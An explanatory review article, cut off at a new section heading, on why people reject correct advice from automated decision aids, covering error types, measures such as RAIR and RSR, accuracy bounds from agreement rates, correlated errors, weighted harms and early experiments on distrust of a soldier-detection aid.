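# Rejecting good automated advice: why people do it, and when more agreement with a decision aid improves decisions

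## What counts as failing to follow good advice

A decision aid is an automated system that recommends an answer or action, such as software that suggests a diagnosis or a cockpit warning that tells a pilot to climb, while a person makes the final decision. It therefore improves decisions only as far as people follow its good advice and reject its bad advice. Psychologists and engineers have studied for decades how well people do this, at first mainly in aviation and industrial control rooms and more recently with machine-learning systems. Much of their work concerns people who follow wrong advice. Rejecting correct advice gets less attention. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 recent experiments and found that 13 measured over-reliance on the aid and only 8 measured under-reliance.

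Suppose a tired patient has a blood test, and the laboratory's software recommends treatment for iron deficiency. The recommendation can be right or wrong, and the doctor can follow it or not, so there are four possible outcomes. If the patient lacks iron and the doctor prescribes it, she has followed correct advice. If the patient lacks iron but the doctor blames overwork and prescribes nothing, she has rejected correct advice, which is an omission error. If the patient's iron is fine and the doctor prescribes it anyway, she has followed wrong advice, which is a commission error. If the patient's iron is fine and the doctor doesn't prescribe it, she has rejected wrong advice. Any final decision that differs from the recommendation is an override, and an override is correct only if the recommendation was wrong and the new decision is right. A doctor who rightly ignores the advice about iron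 but misses an underactive thyroid has therefore made an incorrect override.

These labels depend on the facts about the patient, regardless of what the doctor could have known at the time. If the software was right and she did not follow its advice, she made an omission error, even if she had excellent grounds for doubting it.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, counted all four outcomes. Their 59 nurses and 9 physicians each read 21 fictional cases, all with a diagnosis and a recommendation from a language model, and accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rejected correct advice 112 of the 680 times they saw it (16 percent) and accepted wrong advice 374 of the 748 times they saw it (50 percent). Because they accepted 84 percent of the correct advice, they showed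 some discernment, the ability to follow correct recommendations more often than wrong ones.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. Only 48 percent of the aid's recommendations were correct, because the researchers planted the errors. Half the participants had 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted 50 unrecorded answers as rejections. Excluding those answers, the share of correct advice rejected falls to 13 percent.

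### An older meaning of "omission error"

In much of the research literature, "omission error" means something close to the opposite of failing to follow good advice. The usage comes from Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied automation in aviation. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on that work, Skitka defined an omission error as missing a problem because the aid did not detect it.

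One of the report's experiments shows what they had in mind. Eighty students "flew" a simple simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while they watched four gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them which button to press. On 6 of the 100 events the aid stayed silent. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18, although the gauges and the map showed every event and the students with the aid knew that those instruments were always accurate. (The aid still helped overall: its users got about 89 of the 100 events right, against 84 for the others.)

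Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, explained that omission errors, in Mosier and Skitka's sense, occur when people rely unduly on the absence of a warning and so take no action. In breast screening, the field they studied, the typical case is a radiologist who overlooks a tumour that the software did not mark. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* still uses this older sense for prescribing mistakes that clinicians missed when the software gave no alert, and *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) applies it to tests of AI agents.

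In its older sense, an omission error comes from relying on an aid too much. From here on, the term means failing to follow a correct recommendation, which comes from relying on the aid too little. The two usages are compatible if the aid's silence counts as a recommendation to do nothing. On that reading, the student who missed an event the aid didn't flag was following wrong advice, which is a commission error. "Commission error" keeps roughly its old meaning, though Skitka used it only for people who acted on a wrong instruction without checking other evidence, or despite evidence against it.

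### Disuse, misuse and trust

Omission and commission errors are errors in single decisions. The field's terms for the broader pattern, disuse and misuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, often because of false alarms, and misuse is overreliance on it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

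Here disuse means relying on an aid less than would give the best results, and misuse means relying on it more, so a person can make individual errors without either. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, considered an aid whose mistakes are random, so people cannot tell from the case whether the aid is wrong. If accuracy is all that matters, people should always follow such an aid when it is more accurate than they are on average, and never when it is less accurate. Someone who always follows the better aid will therefore make commission errors without misuse, and someone who always ignores the worse one will make omission errors without disuse.

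Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, while reliance is what the person does. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Schemmer and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a customer distrusts a bank's adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available.

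People's reported trust in a decision aid, or reliance on it, helps predict whether they follow its advice, but it cannot replace a count of their decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. The clinicians in the study by Choudhury and colleagues accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they rated these about 0.8 points lower than correct ones on a seven-point trust scale. One of the three questions behind that score asked how likely they were to act on the advice. Alberdi and colleagues found that prompts from screening software could degrade radiologists' decisions even when the radiologists said they mistrusted it. However,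 they also cite older studies in which trust ratings predicted quite well how often operators used a tool.

### Deciding first, or seeing the advice at once

Choudhury and colleagues showed the case and the advice on the same screen, which researchers call a concurrent design. This design makes decisions hard to count, because when a nurse accepts a correct diagnosis, the advice may have changed her mind, or she may have been about to give that diagnosis herself.

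A sequential, or two-step, design removes the ambiguity. The participant decides alone, sees the aid's recommendation, then decides again. The method comes from research on how people take advice from other people. If the first answer differs from the recommendation and the second matches it, the experimenter has observed the participant change their mind. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the first answer already matched from their measures, arguing that nobody can tell whether the person relied on the aid or on themselves. A concurrent experiment with an unaided control group can still show that advice changed decisions on average, but not which decisions it changed.

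Two-step designs are now standard in this line of work. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a two-step design and 4 used a concurrent one (2 used both). But von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* that changing an answer takes more effort than keeping it, so making people commit to an answer first may create some of the stubbornness that these designs measure.

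A long delay between the unaided and aided decisions also makes it harder to tell whether the advice caused a change. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 clinicians each diagnosed 100 ear images unaided, then again three months later with an aid's predictions in view. Of the 1,300 pairs of diagnoses, 46 went from right to wrong. In 33 of those, the first diagnosis had agreed with the aid's, so the advice can hardly have caused the change. The clinicians probably read the same image differently the second time, which may also explain some of the improvements.

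### The measures and what they hide

Two simple measures describe how often people end up on the aid's side:

$$\text{agreement rate}=\frac{\text{final decisions that match the recommendation}}{\text{all final decisions}}$$

$$\text{switch rate}=\frac{\text{initial disagreements in which the person changes to the aid's answer}}{\text{all initial disagreements}}$$

Neither takes any account of whether the advice was right. The most direct measure of omission errors does, and it works in both designs:

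$$\text{share of correct advice rejected}=\frac{\text{correct recommendations not followed}}{\text{all correct recommendations}}$$

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for two-step experiments that use only cases where advice could have made a difference. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person starts out wrong and the aid is right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the reverse.

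$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right}}{\text{first answer wrong, advice right}}$$

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right}}{\text{first answer right, advice wrong}}$$

Both measures run from 0 to 1. A person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues regard this as a theoretical limit, because nobody can spot a truly random error.

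An invented example shows why these counts are necessary. Three doctors judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases with an aid that is right in 90 of them. The doctors give identical first answers and differ only in what they do next. Their first answers match the aid's in 84 cases, of which 80 are right and 4 are wrong. In the 16 cases where they disagree, the aid is right in 10 and the doctors are right in 6.

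| | Switches when the aid is right | Switches when the aid is wrong | Agreement rate | Switch rate | Omission errors | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 0 of 10 | 0 of 6 | 84% | 0% | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Doctor B | 8 of 10 | 1 of 6 | 93% | 56% | 2 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Doctor C | 3 of 10 | 6 of 6 | 93% | 56% | 7 | 0.30 | 0 |

Doctor A agrees with the aid 84 percent of the time, but only by coincidence. She has never taken its advice, and she made an omission error every time the aid could have corrected her. Doctors B and C have the same agreement rate and the same switch rate, but C rejected correct advice seven times and B only twice.

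The choice of denominator also matters. Doctor A's ten omission errors are 11 percent of the 90 correct recommendations, 63 percent of the 16 disagreements, or 100 percent of the 10 cases in which following the advice would have corrected her error. In their list of formulas, Raees and Papangelis divide under-reliance by initial disagreements, whereas RAIR divides by only the cases in which the advice would have corrected an error. Two experiments can therefore produce very different rates of "under-reliance" for identical behaviour.

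The ear study shows the same thing with real clinicians. They initially disagreed with the aid in 499 readings and switched to its answer in 395, a switch rate of 79 percent. Their final agreement rate was at most 89 percent. In the 104 disagreements where they didn't switch to the aid's answer, they were right in only 33. Since the aid misjudged only 5 of the 100 images, most of the remaining 71 must be omission errors. Based on the counts that Yi and colleagues published, at least 55 were. The same counts give a RAIR between 0.84 and 0.87 and an RSR of about 0.7.

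RAIR and RSR need to be read together, because either one alone can make people's use of advice look better than it is. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 lay people decide whether fictional patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with help from two aids. One aid was trained on balanced data and the other on data in which dengue was heavily over-represented. The researchers picked the cases so that each aid was right exactly half the time. Average RSR was 0.58 with the balanced aid and 0.75 with the skewed one, which on its own looks like healthy scepticism. But RAIR fell from 0.55 to 0.12, which means that when participants started out wrong and the skewed aid was right, they ended up with the right answer only about one time in eight. The researchers suggest that people noticed the skew and stopped listening to the aid. If so, they were not very selective about it, because they still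 gave up a right answer after wrong advice 25 percent of the time, about twice as often as they corrected a wrong answer after right advice.

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Of the 22 experiments in the 2026 review, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 10 reported RAIR, 9 reported RSR, 8 reported agreement and 8 reported switching. Nearly all of them used crowd workers or other lay people, often in tasks outside their expertise. The 22 are among the field's more careful experiments, because Raees and Papangelis excluded those that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Nobody can calculate the number of omission errors from an agreement rate or a switch rate alone.

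## How agreement and reliability together set accuracy

Anyone who knows how reliable an aid is, and how often people agree with it, can work out the best and worst accuracy those people could have. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, did this for yes-or-no decisions, where a person who rejects a wrong answer necessarily ends up with the right one. Each correct final decision is then either a correct recommendation that the person followed or a wrong one that the person overrode:

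$$\text{accuracy}=\text{correct recommendations followed}+\text{wrong recommendations overridden}$$

Both terms are shares of all decisions.

Their example has ten cases, and the aid is right in seven of them. Following every recommendation gives 70 percent accuracy, and overriding every one gives 30 percent. Someone who follows exactly seven can land anywhere from 40 to 100 percent, depending on which seven:

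| Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct overrides | Omission errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 60% |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 40% |

The agreement rate is 70 percent in every row. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had made the same point earlier with an aid that was right two-thirds of the time. (For people who follow 90 percent of that aid's advice they give a range of 43.3 to 77.7 percent, which looks like a slip. Overriding a tenth of the recommendations can move accuracy by at most ten points either way, so the range is 56.7 to 76.7 percent.)

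Write $p$ for the aid's reliability and $A$ for the agreement rate, both as fractions. Schoeffer and colleagues state the limits in three separate cases, which condense to one line:

$$|p+A-1|\;\le\;\text{accuracy}\;\le\;1-|p-A|$$

Perfect accuracy is possible only when $A$ equals $p$, because a perfect decision-maker follows the correct recommendations and no others.

### People who cannot tell good advice from bad

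Suppose a person has no discernment at all, and so follows correct and wrong recommendations equally often. She then follows a share $A$ of the correct ones and overrides a share $1-A$ of the wrong ones, which gives an expected accuracy of

$$\text{accuracy}=pA+(1-p)(1-A)=(1-p)+(2p-1)A$$

More agreement raises such a person's accuracy if the aid is right more than half the time, and lowers it if the aid is right less often than that. With a 90 percent reliable aid, a ten-point increase in agreement adds eight points of accuracy. The same increase adds four points with a 70 percent reliable aid and subtracts two with a 40 percent reliable one.

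If an aid is right 70 percent of the time, a person without discernment will be right 70 percent of the time by following all of its advice, but only 58 percent of the time by following 70 percent of it. This makes some of the field's vocabulary awkward. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest calling it under-reliance when the agreement rate is below the aid's accuracy ($A<p$) and over-reliance when it is above ($A>p$). By that definition, a person without discernment who follows 90 percent of this aid's advice is over-relying on it, although she would do better by following more.

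Counting errors can mislead in the same way. If an aid is right 90 percent of the time and someone follows its advice in 95 percent of cases, chosen at random, she makes an average of 9.5 commission errors (following wrong advice) and 4.5 omission errors (rejecting right advice) per 100 cases. Most of her errors are commission errors, but her accuracy would rise from 86 to 90 percent if she followed all the advice. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point to this apparent contradiction in published experiments, where people do worse than the aid alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little, but most of the loss comes from accepting its wrong advice.

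A person without discernment won't beat the aid on average, but she can do so by luck in a short experiment. In the ten-case example, someone who picks seven recommendations at random to follow will beat the aid's 70 percent if at least six of those seven are correct. The chance of that is 22 in 120, or about 18 percent. Schoeffer and colleagues also calculated a chance of about 31 percent for 100 cases, a 60 percent reliable aid and an agreement rate of 95 percent.

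### What discernment adds

Most people have some discernment. Let $f_c$ be the share of correct recommendations that a person follows and $f_w$ the share of wrong ones. The difference between them is a simple measure of discernment, and substituting it into the definition of accuracy gives

$$\text{accuracy}=(1-p)+(2p-1)A+2p(1-p)(f_c-f_w)$$

The first two terms give the accuracy of a person with no discernment, and the third is what discernment adds. Agreement is multiplied by 0.80 and discernment by 0.18 for a 90 percent reliable aid, compared with 0.20 and 0.48 for a 60 percent reliable aid. How often people follow the aid therefore matters most when it is very reliable, but which recommendations they follow matters more when it is mediocre. If agreement falls by ten points, the gap between $f_c$ and $f_w$ must widen by about 44 points to keep accuracy the same with the 90 percent aid,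 but by only about four points with the 60 percent aid.

The vignette study by Choudhury and colleagues is close to the extreme case. The aid was right only about half the time, so agreeing with it more often would, by itself, have done almost nothing for the clinicians' accuracy. They correctly accepted or rejected its advice 66 percent of the time, which was better than chance only because of their discernment.

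A person can't raise agreement and discernment independently without limit. At 100 percent agreement she follows everything, and the third term is zero.

### A minimum agreement rate for beating the aid

Final decisions are more accurate than the aid alone only if the person makes more correct overrides than omission errors. Only a share $1-p$ of the recommendations are wrong, so at most $1-p$ of all decisions can be correct overrides, and any further overrides must be omission errors. Once overrides exceed $2(1-p)$, the omission errors outnumber the correct overrides no matter how good the person's judgement is. The final decisions are therefore certain to be worse than the aid's whenever

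$$A<2p-1$$

To match the accuracy of a 70 percent reliable aid, people need to agree with it at least 40 percent of the time, which they can easily exceed. The minimum rises to 80 percent for a 90 percent reliable aid and 98 percent for a 99 percent reliable one. In the ear-image study by Yi and colleagues, the aid was right on 95 of 100 images, so the minimum was 90 percent. The clinicians' final agreement rate was at most 89 percent, which is enough to establish that they did worse on average than the aid alone.

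The bound is relative to the aid's performance, so people who fall below it may still do much better than they would unaided. Exceeding the bound does not guarantee better accuracy either.

### A score for the quality of reliance

Since an agreement rate allows a range of accuracies, Schoeffer and colleagues measure the quality of reliance by a person's position within that range:

$$Q=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{lowest possible accuracy}}{\text{highest possible accuracy}-\text{lowest possible accuracy}}$$

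The four rows of the ten-case table have $Q$ scores of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. $Q$ can distinguish between changes in behavior that produce the same accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who follow half of a 70 percent accurate aid's advice at random and are right half the time. One kind of explanation makes them follow 30 percent of the advice, and another makes them follow 90 percent. Accuracy rises to 60 percent in both cases, but $Q$ is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, where every override is an omission error.

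Schoeffer and colleagues say that $Q$ permits comparisons between studies whose aids differ in accuracy, but the score expected from guessing also varies with the aid's accuracy. When the agreement rate is at least as high as the aid's reliability, $p$, a person who chooses at random which recommendations to override has an expected $Q$ of $1-p$, which is 0.4 for a 60 percent aid and 0.1 for a 90 percent aid. It is therefore safer to compare $Q$ with the score for guessing. In one condition of an experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), which Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, the aid was right 67.4 percent of the time, people followed it 85.9 percent of the time, and their accuracy was 61.5 percent. Their $Q$ was 0.29, close to the score of about 0.33 expected from guessing.

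### Why half right is the wrong test for a skilled person

The 50 percent dividing line applies only to people without discernment. Suppose a doctor is right in 70 percent of yes-or-no cases on her own, and her aid is right in 60 percent. If she adopted all the aid's answers, her accuracy would fall from 70 to 60 percent, even though the no-discernment formula implies that she should agree with it more.

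A person can agree with a decision aid more often only by switching to its answer in cases where she now disagrees with it. Each time she switches, she gains a right answer if the aid is right and loses one if it is wrong. Switching therefore improves her accuracy if the aid is right more often than she is in those cases, however reliable it is in the others.

If her errors and the aid's are independent, and she is right with probability $h$, then the aid alone is right in a share $p(1-h)$ of all cases and she alone is right in a share $h(1-p)$. The aid's reliability in the disagreements is

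$$\frac{p(1-h)}{p(1-h)+h(1-p)}$$

This exceeds one half exactly when $p$ is greater than $h$. The table applies the formula to the invented doctor and two aids. Its figures are illustrative calculations, not results from a study.

| Per 100 cases, doctor right in 70 | Aid right in 90 | Aid right in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor and aid agree | 66 | 54 |
| They disagree and the aid is right | 27 | 18 |
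| They disagree and the doctor is right | 7 | 28 |
| Aid's reliability in the disagreements | 79% | 39% |
| Doctor's accuracy if she never switches | 70% | 70% |
| Doctor's accuracy if she always switches | 90% | 60% |

Few people always switch or never do. For those in between, the answer depends on how often they correct a wrong answer after right advice (RAIR) and keep a right answer after wrong advice (RSR):

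$$\text{accuracy}=h+p(1-h)\cdot\text{RAIR}-h(1-p)(1-\text{RSR})$$

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent formula and supplies real values. It combines ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on skin lesions, faked videos, hotel reviews and other material. The aid disagreed with the person and was right in 21 percent of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13 percent. In these disagreements, people adopted the aid's answer 34 percent of the time when it was right and kept their own 80 percent of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, advice corrects an error in about 7 percent of all cases and replaces a right answer with a wrong one in about 3 percent, for a net gain of about 4.5 percentage points. People showed some discernment, since they switched more often to right answers than to wrong ones, but they switched so seldom that they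 gained less than the 8 points they would have gained by switching every time.

The formula holds only if people never abandon an answer that the aid shares, as clinicians in the ear study sometimes did.

The test also relies on averages, but a person may know that she is more accurate on some cases than on others. Suppose the doctor with the 90 percent aid can recognise in advance a quarter of her cases in which she is right 98 percent of the time, and she is right in about 61 percent of the rest. If the aid is equally reliable in both groups, she should keep her own answer in the first group and follow the aid in the second. Her overall accuracy would then be 92 percent, higher than the aid's 90. Complementarity depends on finding such groups, and the same test applies within each one.

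### When person and aid make the same mistakes

Independent errors are unlikely when a doctor and a program read the same scan, because a blurred image will trouble both. Fortunately, the comparison of $p$ with $h$ doesn't depend on independence. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, set out the algebra. If $c$ is the covariance of the two sets of errors, a measure of how far they overlap beyond chance, then

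$$\text{only the aid right}=p(1-h)-c,\qquad \text{only the person right}=h(1-p)-c$$

Subtracting one from the other removes $c$ and leaves $p-h$. Whichever party is more accurate overall is still right more often in the disagreements.

When the doctor's errors overlap more with the aid's, the two disagree less often, and the aid is right in a larger share of the disagreements. If she and her 90 percent aid are both wrong in 6 cases per 100, instead of the 3 that independence implies, the aid alone is right in 24 cases and the doctor alone in 4. The aid is then right in 86 percent of the disagreements, up from 79 percent, and she has fewer chances to improve on it. If she is wrong in every case where the aid is wrong, she can never correct it.

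Shi and colleagues measured how much a language model's errors overlapped with people's on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. The model, Sonnet, was right on 65.3 percent of them. Groups of three people, who answered without seeing the model's answers, were right on 62.5 percent by plurality vote. Only the model was right on 15.5 percent and only the people on 12.7 percent, so when just one was right, it was the model 55 percent of the time. Someone who always picked the right answer whenever either had it would be right on 78 percent of the questions. If the errors had been independent, with the same accuracies, that figure would have been 87 percent.

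Overlap also makes agreement less reassuring. When the doctor and the 90 percent aid agree, they are right about 95 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but only 87.5 percent of the time if she makes every error the aid makes. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) show mathematically, in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, that people who ignore overlap can be worse off with advice than without it. They model a person who treats the aid's recommendation as independent evidence although it draws partly on information she already has. Suppose a blood test puts the odds of a disease at 4 to 1, and the aid reports the same odds after reading the same test. The odds are still 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. A doctor who counts the test twice will think they are 16 to 1, or 94 percent, and may start a treatment that is justified only in near-certain cases.

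In the model of Amin and colleagues, such a person still gains from the aid when little of her information overlaps with the aid's. At intermediate overlap, a weak aid makes her decisions worse, and only a strong one improves them. At high overlap, the best option is to let either her or the aid decide alone. A person who combined the evidence correctly would never decide worse after seeing the recommendation, because she could always ignore it.

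### When one kind of error is worse

Accuracy gives a missed disease the same weight as a needless treatment. Medical statisticians handle unequal harms with a probability threshold for acting. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 percent. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In general, if a miss is $k$ times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is $1/(k+1)$. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* illustrates this with the same ratio of four.

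To see how this affects the disagreement test, suppose one patient in ten has a disease. The invented doctor is right about 70 percent of the sick patients and 70 percent of the healthy ones, the aid is right about 90 percent of each, and their errors are independent. Among 1,000 patients, the aid recommends treatment against her judgement 90 times, and only 27 of those patients are sick. It recommends no treatment against her judgement 250 times, and 243 of those patients are healthy. The aid is therefore right in 79 percent of all disagreements, but in only 30 percent of those where it recommends treatment and 97 percent of those where it recommends none.

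If accuracy were all that mattered, she should therefore accept the aid's advice not to treat and reject its advice to treat. But if missing a disease is four times as bad as treating someone needlessly, she should treat anyone whose risk is above 20 percent. Patients the aid advises treating have a 30 percent risk, so she should follow that advice even though it is probably wrong.

| Policy, per 1,000 patients | Missed disease | Needless treatment | Accuracy | Harm, counting each miss as 4 |
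|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 30 | 270 | 70% | 390 |
| Always follows the aid | 10 | 90 | 90% | 130 |
| Switches only when the aid says "don't treat" | 37 | 27 | 93.6% | 175 |

The most accurate policy is not the least harmful one. Decision curve analysis gives the same ranking through a quantity called net benefit, where $n$ is the number of patients and $p_t$ is the threshold probability:

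$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{true positives}}{n}-\frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

It is 0.068 for always following the aid and 0.056 for the more accurate policy.

A risk score tested in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, erred mainly by being too harsh. The score recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial in which the judge saw the score in only some cases. Without it, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30 percent of cases, and in more than two-thirds of those the recommendation was harsher. The judge agreed with the recommendation slightly more often when the score was available, but misclassified people at about the same rate. The score alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended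 cash bail for people who would not have offended if released. How much that matters depends on how one weighs needless bail against a crime or a missed court date.

The trial also shows that an aid's accuracy cannot always be measured. If the judge requires cash bail, nobody observes how the arrested person would have behaved if released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still estimate the difference in error rates between decisions with and without the score, because the trial randomized which cases included it. They could only calculate upper and lower limits on how the score alone compares with the judge.

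### More than two answers

With several possible diagnoses, a doctor can reject a wrong recommendation and still be wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues restrict their formulas to yes-or-no decisions for this reason. A small change extends the no-discernment formula. If a share $g$ of the overrides of wrong advice lead to the right answer, then

$$\text{accuracy}=pA+g(1-p)(1-A)$$

and more agreement helps whenever $p$ exceeds $g/(1+g)$. With two options, $g$ is 1 and the dividing line is the familiar 50 percent. With four options and a person who picks at random among the other three, $g$ is one-third and the line drops to 25 percent. An aid can be wrong most of the time and still deserve more agreement from someone who has nothing better to go on.

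The comparison of $p$ with $h$ also still applies, though the aid no longer has to be right in half the disagreements. Suppose the aid is right in 40 percent of them, the person in 30 percent, and neither in the remaining 30 percent. Switching to the aid's answer does no harm when both are wrong, so it still improves accuracy on average. The minimum agreement rate is still $2p-1$, because replacing one wrong answer with another can only make it harder to beat the aid.

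Estimates of a quantity are different, because a person can move part of the way towards the advice, so even an aid less accurate than the person can be useful. Suppose the person's estimates have an error variance (average squared error) of 1, the aid's have 4, and the errors are independent and average zero. Giving the aid a weight of 20 percent reduces the variance to 0.8. But if the correlation between the two sets of errors is 0.5 or higher, giving this aid any positive weight increases the variance. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) gives a related result for people who don't know exactly how the errors behave. If the errors are positively correlated, a rule that uses the aid can guarantee an improvement only if the aid is accurate enough and the person's own estimates are noisy enough. Both requirements become stricter as the correlation rises.

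### Separating too little switching from poor choices

A doctor who falls short of the best possible result may be switching too rarely, too often, or in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues devised a benchmark to separate these problems. They define reliance as the switch rate, and they measure performance by payoff, which can be accuracy or can give different errors different weights. They then calculate four quantities:

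- the baseline, which is the better result of always following the aid and always following the person's own first answer;
- the rational benchmark, which is the best average result anyone could get by choosing between the two answers case by case, using all the information available;
- the best average result at the switch rate that the person actually has;
- the person's actual result.

The distance from the second to the third is the loss from wrong reliance, and the distance from the third to the fourth is the loss from poor discernment. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the distance between the baseline and the rational benchmark, which is the most that combining person and aid could add.

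The invented doctor and her 90 percent aid disagree in 34 of 100 cases. Suppose that 6 of these involve symptoms the aid can't detect, and that the doctor is right in 5 of the 6. In the other 28, the aid is right in 26, and nothing distinguishes the 2 exceptions. An ideal decision-maker would keep the doctor's answer in the 6 and switch in the 28, getting 94 cases right, against a baseline of 90. The real doctor switches only 14 times, 11 times to a right answer and 3 times to a wrong one, and gets 78 right. If she had made all 14 switches within the group of 28, she could have expected 13 good switches and 1 bad one, and 82 right answers in total. She therefore loses 12 points by switching too rarely and 4 by switching in the wrong cases. Telling her how reliable the aid is would address the larger loss, and showing her which symptoms it can't detect would address the smaller one.

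Because the losses are measured in payoffs, a person whose switch rate is far from ideal may lose very little. For example, if she and the aid are equally accurate and nothing indicates which is right in a given case, every switch rate gives the same expected result.

Guo and colleagues applied the benchmark to three published experiments and found a different problem in each. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the aid was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers, so the experiment could hardly have shown complementarity. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an aid about as accurate as they were, and did better together than either did alone. They switched to the aid's answer somewhat too often, which caused little loss, and most of their loss came from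 switching in the wrong cases. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the aid's lost less from wrong reliance than those who saw it immediately, but slightly more from poor discernment.

The rational benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is unique, as with written reviews. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treated the correct choice in each observed case as knowable, which they acknowledge gives an upper limit on the benchmark. This can exaggerate the loss from poor discernment, since some of the aid's errors may be impossible for anyone to spot. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a lower limit, and reached the same conclusions.

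## How people come to distrust a reliable aid

The invented doctor in the last example followed her reliable aid too rarely. Psychologists have a fairly simple account of how someone comes to do this. At first she expects the aid to be nearly perfect. Then she sees it make a mistake and trusts it less. She compares her remaining trust with her confidence in her own judgement, decides she would do better alone, and starts rejecting advice that is mostly right.

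Experiments support each of these steps, but people do not always go through all of them. Some keep using an aid after it fails, and others reject more and more of an aid's advice without learning that it made a mistake.

### The camouflaged-soldier experiments

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army, describes a series of experiments with American college students that shows the early steps toward distrust. Students viewed about 200 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army base, for about three-quarters of a second each. About half the slides contained a soldier in camouflage, and the students had to decide whether one was there. Their aid was a "contrast detector", which the researchers described as a program that scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being. It displayed "present" with a red circle or "absent"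 with a green one.

The students began with high expectations of the aid. The researchers warned them that it was imperfect and asked how many errors it would make on 200 slides. The average guess was 14, or 93 percent right. Students who expected advice from a previous participant guessed an average of 46 errors, or 77 percent right. An aid that is right 90 percent of the time would make 20 errors, which is more than the average student expected of a machine but fewer than half the number expected of a person.

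In one group of experiments, the students answered first, rated their confidence, and then saw the aid's answer. After the last slide, the researchers told some of them how many errors they and the aid had made. Each student then chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or for the aid's. They earned 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Among students who learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81 percent chose their own decisions. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67 percent of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

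The students' written reasons varied, so the 81 percent is not purely a measure of distrust. In one experiment, 23 percent wrote that they did not trust the aid as much as themselves. Among students who had learned that they and the aid made about the same number of errors, 71 percent correctly explained that the aid would not have earned them more. Others felt obliged to rely on themselves, a preference someone can have even while thinking the aid is excellent. One wrote that payment for their own performance seemed more "fair". Nine of the 54 students with an automated aid gave a reason of this kind, as did 24 of the 55 whose advice came from another person.

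*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three later studies that examined trust more directly, again using the Fort Sill slides. Students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. Students who were told why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more. A student who knows that the program looks for contrast can perhaps blame a wrong answer on an odd shadow instead of concluding that the program is useless. But the explanation increased trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted.

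### When the advice comes first

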